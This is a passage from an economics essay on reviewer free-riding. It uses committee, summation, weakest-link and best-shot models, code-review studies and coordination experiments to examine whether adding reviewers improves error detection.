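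This objection is much weaker if people can talk first. Gerling and colleagues note that Coughlan found unanimity better than majority rule when jurors share their evidence before voting or when they risk a mistrial. Reviewers can usually explain a flag, and a colleague who learns that a figure doesn't match its source can check the source. The problem is more serious where reviewers only tick a box.

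### Committees that have to gather information

Economists have studied committees whose members must spend money or attention to get information. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, responded to American judges who considered juries of six inferior to juries of twelve. A classic argument for large juries is the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, if each member's information is no worse in a larger group. Mukhopadhaya argued that it does get worse, because each juror has less reason to be attentive, and that a larger jury may therefore make worse decisions.

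In his simplest case, which Gerling and colleagues retell, two jurors can each buy perfect knowledge of the defendant's guilt and share it. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to each of them, the knowledge costs 0.1, and they get nothing if neither buys it. A lone juror would always buy it. With two jurors, there is an equilibrium in which each buys it 90% of the time, so 1% of the time neither does.

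When information is imperfect, a second juror's evidence is also useful in itself, so the effect of adding jurors depends on the model's assumptions. *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) reworks the model for jurors who are right 75% of the time if they pay attention, at a cost of 0.1. If a jury in which nobody pays attention earns nothing, as Mukhopadhaya assumed, accuracy is highest with three jurors. If such a jury instead tosses a coin and is right half the time, inattention does less harm, and accuracy falls as the jury grows, from 75% with one juror to about 71% with three.

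Both results also assume that identical jurors behave alike, each paying attention with the same probability. Bag and colleagues show that in other equilibria some jurors never pay attention and the rest behave like a smaller jury, so extra jurors leave accuracy unchanged. Neither kind of equilibrium is better for everybody, so there is no obvious reason to expect one rather than the other. Guha (2016), in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, finds that small panels also do better when jurors don't pool what they know, again assuming that identical jurors behave alike, and also that inattentive ones are as likely to be right as wrong.

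Another important assumption is that attention is all or nothing. If members can choose how much to learn, each may learn less in a larger group while the group as a whole still knows more. Gerling and colleagues report that in a model by Martinelli, a very large electorate almost always chooses correctly if the first bit of information takes little enough effort to acquire. Reviewers are probably closer to this case than to that of jurors who either listen or don't, since a reviewer can always read for another ten minutes. But if she needs an hour to understand the material before she can find any errors, the all-or-nothing model may describe her better.

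These models therefore don't establish an ideal number of reviewers. In Bag and colleagues' example, a single juror is best once they account for the effort attention requires. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022), which allows payments to committee members, concludes instead that the best committee under majority rule is small but always has more than one member.

In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) lets the designer choose the size of the committee and the number of votes needed to change the status quo. An extra member brings more information but makes each vote less likely to decide the outcome, and beyond some size nobody gathers any information. He finds that, whatever the members' preferences and the cost of information, near-unanimity can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. According to Gerling and colleagues,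 the required share of votes should never be much higher than the accuracy of a single member.

Suppose that ten reviewers must all approve an output before release, and that each approves 70% of good outputs. The chance that the other nine all approve a good output is 4%, so a reviewer who works hard to establish that it is sound will nearly always have wasted her time. If each approved 98% of good outputs, the chance would be 83%. An organisation that wants to let anyone stop the work should therefore keep false alarms rare, because they discourage effort as well as cause delay.

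Persico assumes identical committee members who vote without talking. In *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, Zhao (2018) lets the designer choose members with different leanings and finds that unanimity is then best. One member with a moderate bias effectively makes the decision, and all the others lean strongly the opposite way and provide information. Persico also considers only rules that count votes against a threshold. In *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) drop this restriction, mentioning journal referees as an example, and find that the best rule sometimes ignores part of what members report. This makes poorer use of the evidence but gives more members a reason to gather it.

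### Scores instead of votes

A vote also discards information, because a reviewer who is nearly certain of an error and one who vaguely suspects one each raise a single flag. An organisation can instead ask reviewers to score how strongly they suspect an error, and stop the work if the total is high enough.

Suppose each reviewer gives every output a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for good outputs and 1.8 for bad ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who flags anything above 1.28 flags 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, as in the table. The organisation could instead add up three independent scores and stop any output whose total exceeds a limit. If the limit is set to stop 2.8% of good outputs, as under majority rule, adding scores stops 89% of bad ones, compared with 78% under majority rule. If the limit is set to stop 27.1% of good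 outputs, as when one flag is enough to stop an output, adding scores stops 99.4% of bad ones, compared with 97.3% under the one-flag rule.

Pooled scores are a form of summation, since evidence from one reviewer can make up for a lack of evidence from another. Only total effort matters if each reviewer works like an instrument taking repeated independent measurements and the organisation gives more weight to scores based on longer reading. With equal weights, a careless reviewer can do harm. If one of the three gives scores at random, the group stops only 57% of bad outputs, compared with 74% at the same 2.8% false-alarm rate if that reviewer's score is left out.

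Scores also let reviewers exaggerate. In a model by Cai that Gerling and colleagues describe, the person in charge decides by the average of all reports, and members who favour one outcome overstate their findings in that direction. The person in charge can correct for the exaggeration on average, but doesn't know how much any one member's preferences have affected her report. A reviewer who wants to stop the work can likewise exaggerate by giving the highest possible score, which may come close to a veto when scores are averaged.

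## Summation: why adding reviewers may leave detection unchanged

If one flag is enough to stop the work and reviewers miss errors independently, detection under the exponential law depends on their total effort. Three reviewers who each put in 2.3 units, the effort each would make alone, would catch 99.9% of errors. But none of them has a reason to work that hard if she expects the others to. Varian shows that their combined effort may be no greater than what one of them would make alone.

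### One reviewer's worth of effort

In Varian's model, reviewer 1 gains by reading on as long as v₁P′(x₁ + x₂), the value to her of a little more effort, is greater than its cost, c₁. A lone reviewer follows the same rule, except that here the total has taken the place of her own effort. She therefore wants the total to reach her stand-alone effort, x̄₁, and supplies whatever is missing:

x₁ = x̄₁ − x₂, or zero if x₂ is already larger than x̄₁.

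Each hour that her colleague reads saves her exactly one hour.

In the example with three reviewers, where a catch is worth 10 to each and a unit of effort costs 1, each wants total effort, X, to reach ln 10, or 2.30 units. Any division of the 2.30 units among the three is an equilibrium. They might do 0.77 units each, or one might do everything while the others approve without reading. Either way, the group catches 90% of errors, and adding a fourth reviewer with the same stakes would not change that.

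The best total for the group does rise with its size, because each error caught benefits more people. With n reviewers, the group should continue until 10n exp(−X) = 1, which gives X = ln(10n).

| Reviewers | Total effort they choose | Errors caught | Best total for the group | Errors caught at that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 2.30 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.30 | 90% | 3.00 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.30 | 90% | 3.40 | 96.7% |
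| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 4.61 | 99% |

A group of n reviewers thus misses n times as many errors as would be best for its members. Three reviewers lose little by this, since their joint benefit net of effort is 24.7 and the maximum possible is 25.6. These figures leave out everyone else who relies on the report, and a missed error may harm those readers far more than it harms the reviewers.

Extra reviewers lighten the work, since three people can share what one would otherwise do alone. But if a lone reviewer catches 90% of errors, three reviewers in equilibrium still miss one in ten. An organisation that knows the lone reviewer's rate may multiply the miss probabilities and wrongly expect three reviewers to miss only one error in a thousand.

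### When reviewers have different stakes

Now suppose that a catch is worth 20 to one of the three reviewers and still 10 to each of the others. Her stand-alone effort is ln 20, or 3.00 units, so she keeps reading after the total reaches 2.30. The others then cut back because their last few minutes of reading weren't worth the effort. She makes up the difference, and this continues until she is doing all 3.00 units herself. Varian concludes that under summation, the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines how reliable the system is, and everyone else free-rides on her.

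The reviewer who does all the work may be the wrong person to do it. Suppose an expert values a catch at 10 and has an effort cost of 1 per unit, while a slower colleague values it at 40 and has an effort cost of 2. The colleague has the higher ratio of value to cost, 20 against 10, so she does all the work. She puts in 3.00 units at a cost of about 6 and catches 95% of errors. If the expert did the work, the effort that maximizes their combined net benefit would be 3.91 units, which would cost 3.9 and catch 98%.

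Varian shows that under summation, a larger group is also more reliable if its members have different costs of effort, because it is more likely to include someone whose cost is low. Suppose each reviewer's benefit-cost ratio is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20. One reviewer picked at random catches 88% of errors on average, and a group of three catches 93%. Only the reviewer with the highest ratio does any work, though, so an organisation that could identify her in advance would get the same result by asking her alone.

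### Cheng's model of redundant checkers

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, concludes that a larger team can even be less reliable than a smaller one. The paper was motivated by Scott Sagan's argument that adding guards at nuclear sites may not make the sites more secure.

In the model, n people independently monitor a system that contains an error with probability q. If nobody finds the error, the system crashes and each of them suffers a punishment B. Member i chooses a miss probability mᵢ directly, and a lower one costs more effort. She minimises

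q m₁m₂…mₙB + c(mᵢ),

where c(mᵢ) is the cost of achieving mᵢ. A small cut in her own miss probability reduces her expected punishment in proportion to the chance that all her colleagues miss the error. She stops when this benefit equals the marginal cost of a further cut, |c′(mᵢ)|. If all members choose the same m, then

q mⁿ⁻¹B = |c′(m)|.

When the team grows, each member's vigilance matters less, so each chooses a higher m. This is the free-rider effect. Whether the system as a whole becomes safer depends on how far they relax. Multiplying both sides by m gives

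q mⁿB = m|c′(m)|.

The left-hand side is the chance of a crash times the punishment. As the miss probability m rises, the right-hand side falls only if marginal monitoring cost falls by more than 1% for each 1% rise in m. A larger team therefore lowers the chance of a crash only if the elasticity of that cost with respect to m is greater than 1.

If the elasticity equals 1, each halving of the miss probability takes the same amount of extra reading time, whether from 100% to 50% or from 10% to 5%. If it is above 1, each further halving takes more time than the last, as it does for a reviewer who tires. If it is below 1, each takes less, as it may for a reviewer who needs time to get into the material.

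The exponential law with a constant cost per unit of effort is exactly the case in between. A reviewer needs −ln m units of effort to reach a miss probability of m. At a cost of 1 per unit, the marginal cost of lowering m is 1/m, so m|c′(m)| is 1 for every m. With qB = 10, as in the example with three reviewers, mⁿ is 1/10 for a team of any size. Each member of a team of three misses 46% of errors and each member of a team of ten misses 79%, but each team as a whole misses 10%. Cheng's condition and Varian's result therefore both imply that, with an elasticity of 1, adding identical reviewers neither helps nor harms detection.

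The table gives the group's detection rate in Cheng's equilibrium for three kinds of reviewer, again with qB = 10. Tiring reviewers detect an error with probability 1 − exp(−√x), at a cost of 1 per unit of x. For reviewers with an elasticity of ½, reducing the miss probability to m costs 2(1 − √m).

| Reviewers | Elasticity of ½ | Exponential law (elasticity of 1) | Tiring reviewers (elasticity above 1) |
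|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 3 | 94% | 90% | 87% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 94% |

The costs differ between columns, so only the changes from row to row are comparable. Reviewers who tire free-ride too. Three of them together put in 1.35 units of effort, less than the 1.76 units that one would put in alone, but they catch more errors because all of them are still fresh. Tiring also makes the division of labour less all-or-nothing than in Varian's model. If two such reviewers have benefit-cost ratios of 10 and 20, both work, and the less motivated one does a fifth of the reading.

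### Can more reviewers mean less detection?

In the column for an elasticity of ½, adding a second reviewer raises the share of missed errors from 1% to nearly 5%. This is the clearest illustration of Cheng's claim, but it depends on both reviewers continuing to do equal amounts of work, and Cheng considers only equilibria of this kind. Cheng's condition also determines whether reviewers would stay in such an equilibrium.

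If one reviewer relaxes and her miss probability rises by 1%, a second reviewer's benefit from lowering her own miss probability also rises by 1%. The second reviewer works harder until her marginal cost is 1% higher, which cuts her miss probability by 1% divided by the elasticity. Around the equal-effort equilibrium, the slope of a reviewer's response to any one colleague is therefore −1 divided by the elasticity.

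With an elasticity of ½, the slope is −2, so if one reviewer lapses slightly, the other's best reply is a correction twice as large. The first reviewer can then relax further, by up to twice the size of that correction. More generally, if two reviewers' miss probabilities differ by a small amount d, their best replies differ by d divided by the elasticity. This holds in a team of any size because the other members affect both reviewers equally. If everyone moves gradually towards their best reply, a gap between two reviewers widens when the elasticity is below 1 and closes when it is above 1. The gap stays the same when the elasticity is exactly 1, which is why identical reviewers in Varian's model can split the work in any way.

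So the equal-effort equilibrium is unstable in exactly the cases where Cheng finds that a larger team is less reliable. Effort drifts towards a single active reviewer. In the two-person example, one stops reading and the other lowers her miss probability to 1%, as she would if she were alone. The idle reviewer has no reason to start again, since her colleague misses so few errors. Detection returns to 99%, the same as with one reviewer.

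This outcome is also better for the pair. Their expected punishment and effort total 2.0, compared with 3.1 when they share the work equally. The active reviewer is worse off, though, with a total of 1.9 instead of 1.5, and might resist taking on the whole job. Reviewers who meet on one anonymous panel and never learn how carefully the others read may also have no chance to adjust, and could each assume that everyone does an equal share. Cheng's result is more plausible there than in a team that works together every week.

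Shared blame is probably a better reason to expect more reviewers to catch less. Varian's result on group size and Cheng's model both hold each reviewer's stake in a missed error fixed, however many colleagues she has. If three reviewers instead split the blame, a catch is worth only 10/3 to each. Under the exponential law, they choose a total effort of ln(10/3), or 1.20 units, and catch 70% of errors, while a single reviewer who took all the blame would catch 90%. This decline doesn't depend on how they divide the work.

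### Evidence from code review

Software projects offer a rough test of these predictions because they often record who reviewed each code change and which changes later caused problems. Many programmers expect more reviewers to help, citing "Linus's law" that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

Findings on the number of reviewers conflict. *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues, 2014) studied 159,254 code reviews in the Chromium browser project and found that files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain a security vulnerability, even after allowing for file size. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in the related Chromium OS project with 374 that missed one, and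 found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser and likewise found no link between the number of reviewers and the chance that a change would break something that had worked before.

Other results favour more participation. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues traced bugs at Mozilla back to the changes that introduced them and found that 54% of reviews had missed a bug. Reviewers were less likely to miss bugs when more developers joined the discussion, but more likely to miss them when more developers were copied in. Being copied in may have little to do with reading the change, since people are on the copy list for many reasons, including having reported the bug. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy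 of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports both a link between few reviewers and missed bugs and the opposite finding that vulnerable files tend to have more reviewers.

None of these results shows how much reviewers free-ride, partly because teams don't assign reviewers at random. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors however many reviewers there are, as in Varian's equilibrium. Suppose also that a team gives routine changes one reviewer and risky changes three, and that 10% of the routine changes and 40% of the risky ones contain an error. Errors will then get through in 1% of the changes with one reviewer and 4% of those with three, so extra reviewers will look harmful even though they have no effect.

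Researchers can adjust for the risks they can measure, such as the size of a change, but reviewers may know about others, such as a component's history of defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that a large number of earlier defects raised the probability of new ones by 31% to 74%, while measures of review had only an indirect effect.

A suspected error can also lead to more reviewers being added. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) examined 71 Chromium reviews in which somebody raised a security concern. In 55% of these reviews, more than two reviewers took part and one of them raised the concern, which the researchers treat as initial evidence in favour of larger groups. But in three of the reviews, a reviewer had called in a security expert, who then found the flaw. The sample also contains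 only successful reviews, so it can't show how often large groups find nothing.

The records also don't show how hard each person looked, which is the most important quantity. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) had to infer haste from the time between a change's submission and its approval, because reviewers don't record how long they spend reading. In two releases of the Qt software framework and one of the ITK image-analysis toolkit, they found more defects after release in components where many changes had been accepted without discussion. This suggests that careless review lets errors through, but a single reviewer with nobody to rely on can also be careless.

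Even a reliable finding that adding reviewers doesn't change detection would have more than one possible explanation. Three reviewers who free-ride as Varian predicts catch 90% of errors between them. Three who each put in the full 2.30 units of effort also catch 90% if they all find the same errors. Paul and colleagues give some reason to take this overlap seriously. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can spot from a few lines of code, but missed 72 of 81 failures to check input properly. If most reviewers struggle to find the same kinds of defect, adding another reviewer will help little, however hard everyone works.

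At Mozilla, the number of reviewers also varied little, since the average change received only 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues could, however, compare requests sent to a named reviewer with requests sent to a group, any member of which could take the review. The odds of a later breakage were 30% lower for group requests, and approval took about as long, although group requests would have been expected to do worse if members left the work to each other. The researchers suggest that people who choose a review themselves may be better suited to it than those the author picks, or that teams that rarely use group requests may have more breakages. Usually only one person completed the review, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of several people reading the same change.

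An experiment at Meta avoided the problem of selection by randomizing reviewer assignment. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that the company divided 12,500 authors into two conditions. In one, when an author had asked only a group for a review, the system also assigned one of the three most suitable individuals. This cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%, with no significant change in how long reviewers spent on each one. The result suggests that members of a group wait for one another, but the delay is only indirect evidence of how carefully they read once they start. To measure free-riding in detection, a company would have to vary the number of reviewers at random, plant known errors in the code, and record which ones each reviewer found.

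## Weakest-link: when every reviewer must do the work

Under weakest-link, an hour of reading by one reviewer gives a colleague a reason to read for an hour too, whereas under summation it saves the colleague an hour. The earlier examples of weakest-link review were a false claim hidden in the part that gets the lightest reading, and nested reviewers who must all flag an error to stop the work. Hirshleifer expected the least free-riding in such cases, and he was right when the reviewers are identical and trust each other.

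### Matching the lowest effort

In the example with three reviewers, a catch is worth 10 to each and a unit of effort costs 1. A reviewer who reads more than her least careful colleague wastes the difference. If she reads less than both colleagues, she determines the result herself, and she gains by reading on until she reaches her stand-alone effort of 2.30 units. So she matches the lower of her colleagues' efforts, but never goes above 2.30. For two people, Varian writes this rule as

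x₁ = min(x₂, x̄₁),

where x̄₁ is the first person's stand-alone effort.

Any effort level from 0 to 2.30 is therefore an equilibrium if all three reviewers choose it. If each reads for one unit, they catch 63% of errors, and each gains 5.3 after subtracting her effort. At 2.30 units, they catch 90% and each gains 6.7. If nobody reads, they catch nothing, but none of them would gain by reading alone.

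The highest of these equilibria is also the best outcome for the group. Raising the minimum by one unit takes an extra unit of effort from each reviewer, so the group's added effort and benefit are both three times those of one reviewer. The group's condition, 30 exp(−x) = 3, is therefore the same as each reviewer's own, 10 exp(−x) = 1. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical people.

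Weakest-link is an inefficient way to organise a review, even without free-riding. The three reviewers put in 6.9 units of effort between them to catch 90% of errors, while under summation they would catch the same 90% with 2.3. Their joint benefit net of effort is 20.1 when they cooperate perfectly under weakest-link, compared with 24.7 when they free-ride under summation. Hirshleifer's ranking considers only how far provision falls short of the best level, and that level is lower under weakest-link because each improvement requires work from everybody.

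### Unequal reviewers

When reviewers have different stakes or costs, the one with the lowest benefit-cost ratio limits the rest, and voluntary effort again falls short of what is best for the group. If a catch is worth 20 to the first reviewer, 10 to the second and 5 to the third, the third stops at ln 5, or 1.61 units of effort, and the others have no reason to read for longer. They catch 80% of errors. The best effort for the three together would be 2.46 units each, which would catch 91%.

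Going from 1.61 to 2.46 units would leave the third reviewer worse off by 0.3 and the first better off by 1.4. Both would therefore gain if the first took over one of the third's other chores in return.

Varian concludes that a larger group of unequal people is less reliable under weakest-link, because it is more likely to include somebody with a low ratio. Suppose again that each reviewer's ratio is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20, and that the group always reaches its best equilibrium:

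| Reviewers | Errors caught under summation | Errors caught under weakest-link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% |

An organisation that can't tell in advance which reviewer will be least motivated has a reason to keep a weakest-link group small. Replacing or helping the least motivated reviewer would improve error detection more than encouraging the others.

### When the probabilities multiply

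Divided work usually follows the product rule rather than a strict minimum. Suppose the report has three parts with an error in each, each reviewer reads one part, and the report is worth 10 to each of them only if all three errors are caught. Reviewer 1 can expect

10(1 − exp(−x₁))(1 − exp(−x₂))(1 − exp(−x₃)) − x₁.

The same formula applies when it takes three independent flags to stop the work.

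If all three choose the same effort x, none of them gains by changing it when

10 exp(−x)(1 − exp(−x))² = 1.

The squared term is the chance that both colleagues succeed, and her own catch is worth nothing unless they do. The equation has two solutions. The reviewers clean the whole report 65% of the time at 2.02 units each, but only 7% of the time at 0.53 units each. There is a third equilibrium in which nobody reads anything, because a reviewer can't save the report if her colleagues do nothing.

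For the group as a whole, the 10 on the left becomes 30, and the best effort is 3.33 units each, which cleans the report 90% of the time. Even the best equilibrium falls well short of this. Under the product, unlike under a strict minimum, a reviewer who reads more than the others benefits them too, but she counts only her own third of the gain. Reviewers therefore still free-ride, even though their efforts are complements.

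The problem grows quickly if each additional reviewer brings another part that takes as long to search:

| Reviewers and parts | Effort each in the best equilibrium | Chance of a clean report | Best effort each for the group | Chance of a clean report at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.18 | 79% | 2.94 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.02 | 65% | 3.33 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 44% | 3.61 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 3.82 | 90% |

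With five reviewers, the only equilibrium is for nobody to read, though all five would be better off if each put in 3.82 units of effort. Each reviewer would have to rely on four colleagues, and however hard they all work, her last bit of effort burdens her more than it benefits her.

This collapse occurs because a single remaining error makes the report worthless. If each of three errors instead does a third of the harm, catching one is worth 10/3 to a reviewer whatever the others do. She reads for 1.20 units and catches the error in her part 70% of the time. That is still less reading than the 2.30 units that would be best for the group, but her colleagues' carelessness no longer discourages her.

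### Experiments on minimum effort

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test of which equilibrium a group reaches. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and learned the group's lowest choice after each round. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of her own.

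If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. As in the reviewers' case, any number was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and the highest was best for everyone.

The students began with widely varying efforts, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest. Their behaviour when the economists made effort free suggests that they had not simply misunderstood the game. 84% immediately chose 7, the highest effort, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, this recent success did not give them enough confidence to stay at 7, and 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

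Some of the same students then played in pairs for the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, although they had already seen large groups fail. When they changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend.

The payoffs help explain why group size matters so much. A student choosing between 7 and 1 does better with 7 only if the chance that everyone else also chooses 7 is at least 50%. In a pair, she needs to be 50% sure of one person, but in a group of 16 she needs to be more than 95% sure of each of the others, if they choose independently. Crawford calls this doubt about what others will do *strategic uncertainty*. He argues that people learn from earlier rounds, and that the best equilibrium is fragile in a large group because a single low choice makes low effort the better choice for everyone.

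Large groups don't always settle at the lowest effort level, though. Crawford also describes later experiments by the same economists in which pay depended on the group's median effort, with a penalty for being far from it. Groups of nine usually settled at the median of their first round. One careless member can lower the minimum but has little effect on the median, which is an argument for not letting a review depend on its least careful reviewer.

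These experiments simplify reviewing. The students were told the exact lowest effort after each round, whereas reviewers may not learn for months, if ever, that somebody skimmed. It's hard to say whether this lack of feedback helps or hurts. Reviewers who never hear of a lapse have no reason to lower their own effort in response, but two conscientious reviewers also can't build trust by observing each other's work.

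### Not knowing a colleague's costs

Reviewers who want to do their part may also not know how busy the others are. Suppose the strict minimum applies, and each of the three reviewers has a 10% chance of being too busy to read. A reviewer who has time knows there is only an 81% chance that both colleagues will read. She stops when 10 × 0.81 × exp(−x) = 1, at 2.09 units instead of 2.30. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine colleagues read is 39%, and she stops at 1.35. Busy reviewers do harm both by not reading and by making everyone else's reading less worthwhile.

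Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a more general case in which each person knows her own cost of effort but only how likely each possible cost is for the others. In their best equilibrium, when contributions fall steadily as costs rise, a person with cost c contributes an amount g such that

v′(g)H(c) = c.

Here v′(g) is her benefit from a small increase in the shared level, and H(c) is the chance that nobody else has a higher cost than hers. Because people with higher costs contribute less, H(c) is also the chance that everyone else contributes at least as much as she does. She discounts the benefit of her effort by the chance that somebody else will contribute less and so limit the shared level.

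Nobody contributing is always an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, everyone except a person with the highest possible cost contributes less than she would if she could count on the others to match her. The shared level is therefore usually lower than even the member with the highest actual cost would have liked.

One of Barbieri and Malueg's examples allows a comparison of group sizes. The benefit from a shared level of G is G − G²/2, and costs lie between 0 and 1. For the table, most people have low costs and the average is 0.2. (The chance that a person's cost is below c is the fourth root of c.)

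| Group size | Average shared level when costs are private | Average shared level when everyone knows all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 |

Part of the decline would occur even if everyone knew each other's effort costs, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost. The difference between the columns is the loss from not knowing those costs. With five people, the entire benefit is lost because nobody contributes, even though the level all five would be willing to support averages 0.44.

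The published version, *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019), concludes that everybody gains when even one person's costs are likely to be lower. That person contributes more, and the others respond by contributing more themselves. The paper also finds that everyone can be worse off when the group members' costs are more alike, though one might expect the group to do better.

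### Not knowing how much effort is enough

A reviewer rarely knows how much reading it will take to find an error. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty under both weakest-link and summation. They put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each 20 tokens. Each contributed token paid every group member €0.05. A student's first ten contributed tokens cost her €0.10 each, and any more cost €0.50 each. If the group failed to reach a threshold, every member lost €15.

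Under weakest-link, each member had to contribute at least the threshold amount. Under summation, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person. Others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. Within these ranges, every whole number was equally likely under weakest-link, and every possible group total was equally likely under summation. Before contributing, each member could make a non-binding pledge and propose a total for the group.

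| Threshold per person | Chance of success under weakest-link | Chance of success under summation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

Uncertainty did great damage under weakest-link but had no significant effect under summation, which differs from what standard theory had suggested. In theory, when the range is wide, one member's tokens change the chance of success only slightly under summation, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Under weakest-link, cooperative equilibria remain at every level from 10 to 20 tokens.

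People did not contribute less on average when the threshold was uncertain. The difference came from a few members who contributed very little. With a known threshold, 99% of the students in the weakest-link groups contributed at least 15 tokens, whereas with the wide range, 5% contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include someone who gave nothing, and 40% of the wide-range groups were certain to fail because somebody had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold. Under summation, other members could make up the shortfall.

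The weakest-link result is large, though it comes from only eight to ten groups in each condition. The summation result is less certain, because earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg found that a wide range cut success from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues think the results may differ because of how closely people kept their pledges. In their experiment, most people gave about what they had promised, while people in one of the earlier experiments gave about half of what they had promised.

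If the result carries over to reviewing, an organisation with a weakest-link task should give reviewers a definite target, such as checking every figure against its source. Unlike "read carefully", this instruction gives everyone the same idea of what the others will do, although it doesn't tell them how much reading is needed to find the error.

### What communication changes

Carlsson and colleagues also had each student play a first round without pledges. With a known threshold, success in the weakest-link groups rose from 30% without pledges to 90% with them. In the summation groups it rose from 30% to 60%. With the wide range, pledges raised success from 2% to 15% under weakest-link and from 37% to 50% under summation. Because the round without pledges always came first, practice could explain some of the improvement. However, the students did not learn the first round's results before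 playing the second, and they played it in new groups.

Pledges suit the weakest-link case because a person who expects the others to keep their word has no reason to break her own. With a known threshold, 77% of the students in weakest-link groups contributed exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52% under summation, where a member can hope that others will cover for her. Three reviewers who each promise 2.30 units under the strict minimum likewise have no reason to read less, since each would lose more from missed errors than she would gain in saved time. Varian argues that a legal standard of care can also lead people to the best equilibrium by giving them a common target, and that acting in turn can do the same.

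Talking can also help when costs are private. Barbieri and Malueg show that if people can state their exact costs before contributing, there is an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth and then contributes the amount that the highest-cost person prefers. A person who exaggerated her cost would risk lowering the shared level below what she wants, and one who understated it might lead the group to aim for more than she is willing to do. In the earlier table, honest statements of cost would move a group from the private column to the known one.

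Vague messages don't work as well. In another of their examples, two people can say only whether their costs are likely to be low or high, before either knows her exact cost. Each wants the other to believe her costs are likely to be low, because the other will then contribute more, so neither can believe the other's message and the messages change nothing. For reviewers, "I can give this forty minutes on Thursday" may therefore be much more useful than "I'll try to have a good look at it".

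Promises can help less when detection probabilities multiply. Three reviewers who would otherwise read nothing can promise to read for 2.02 units each and keep to it, because none of them would then gain by reading less. The group would do best if each read for 3.33 units, but a reviewer who believes her colleagues will do so maximizes her own payoff by reading for only 2.23 units. She would keep a promise to read for 3.33 units only if she cared about keeping her word or about the other two reviewers' share of the benefit.

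## Best-shot: when one thorough reviewer is enough

Best-shot applies when one flag stops the work and catches are nested, meaning that whoever reads longest finds everything the others would have found. One thorough reading is then as good as three, so only one reviewer has to promise to read the report, and the others can do something else. The reviewers still have to settle who will read it, whereas under weakest-link, promises work when all the reviewers make the same one.

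### Why only one reviewer works

In the example with three reviewers, a catch is worth 10 to each and a unit of effort costs 1. Suppose one reviewer reads for 2.30 units, another for 1.50, and the third not at all. The second finds nothing that the first doesn't find, so she could stop reading and the group would catch as many errors. If both read for 2.30 units, either could stop without changing the result.

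In a *pure* equilibrium, everyone makes a definite choice instead of choosing at random. Under best-shot, at most one reviewer works in such an equilibrium. She has nobody to rely on, so she puts in her stand-alone effort of 2.30 units and catches 90% of errors. She gains 6.7 after subtracting her effort, while each idle colleague gains 9. A colleague who wanted to improve on her reading would have to start from the beginning and put in more effort than she did, and would end up with 6.7 instead of 9.

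There are three equilibria of this kind, one for each reviewer. In other equilibria, the reviewers choose their efforts at random and may all shirk at once. In one of these, there is a 3% chance that nobody reads.

A reviewer's best response to a colleague's effort is all or nothing. If the colleague reads for 1 unit, the reviewer gains 6.3 by doing nothing and 6.7 by reading for the full 2.30 units herself, so she reads, and the colleague's unit adds nothing. If the colleague reads for 1.2 units, the reviewer gains 7.0 by doing nothing, so she doesn't read. She switches from reading to doing nothing when the colleague's effort reaches 1.11 units. Under summation, she would have topped up the colleague's effort to 2.30 units in both cases.

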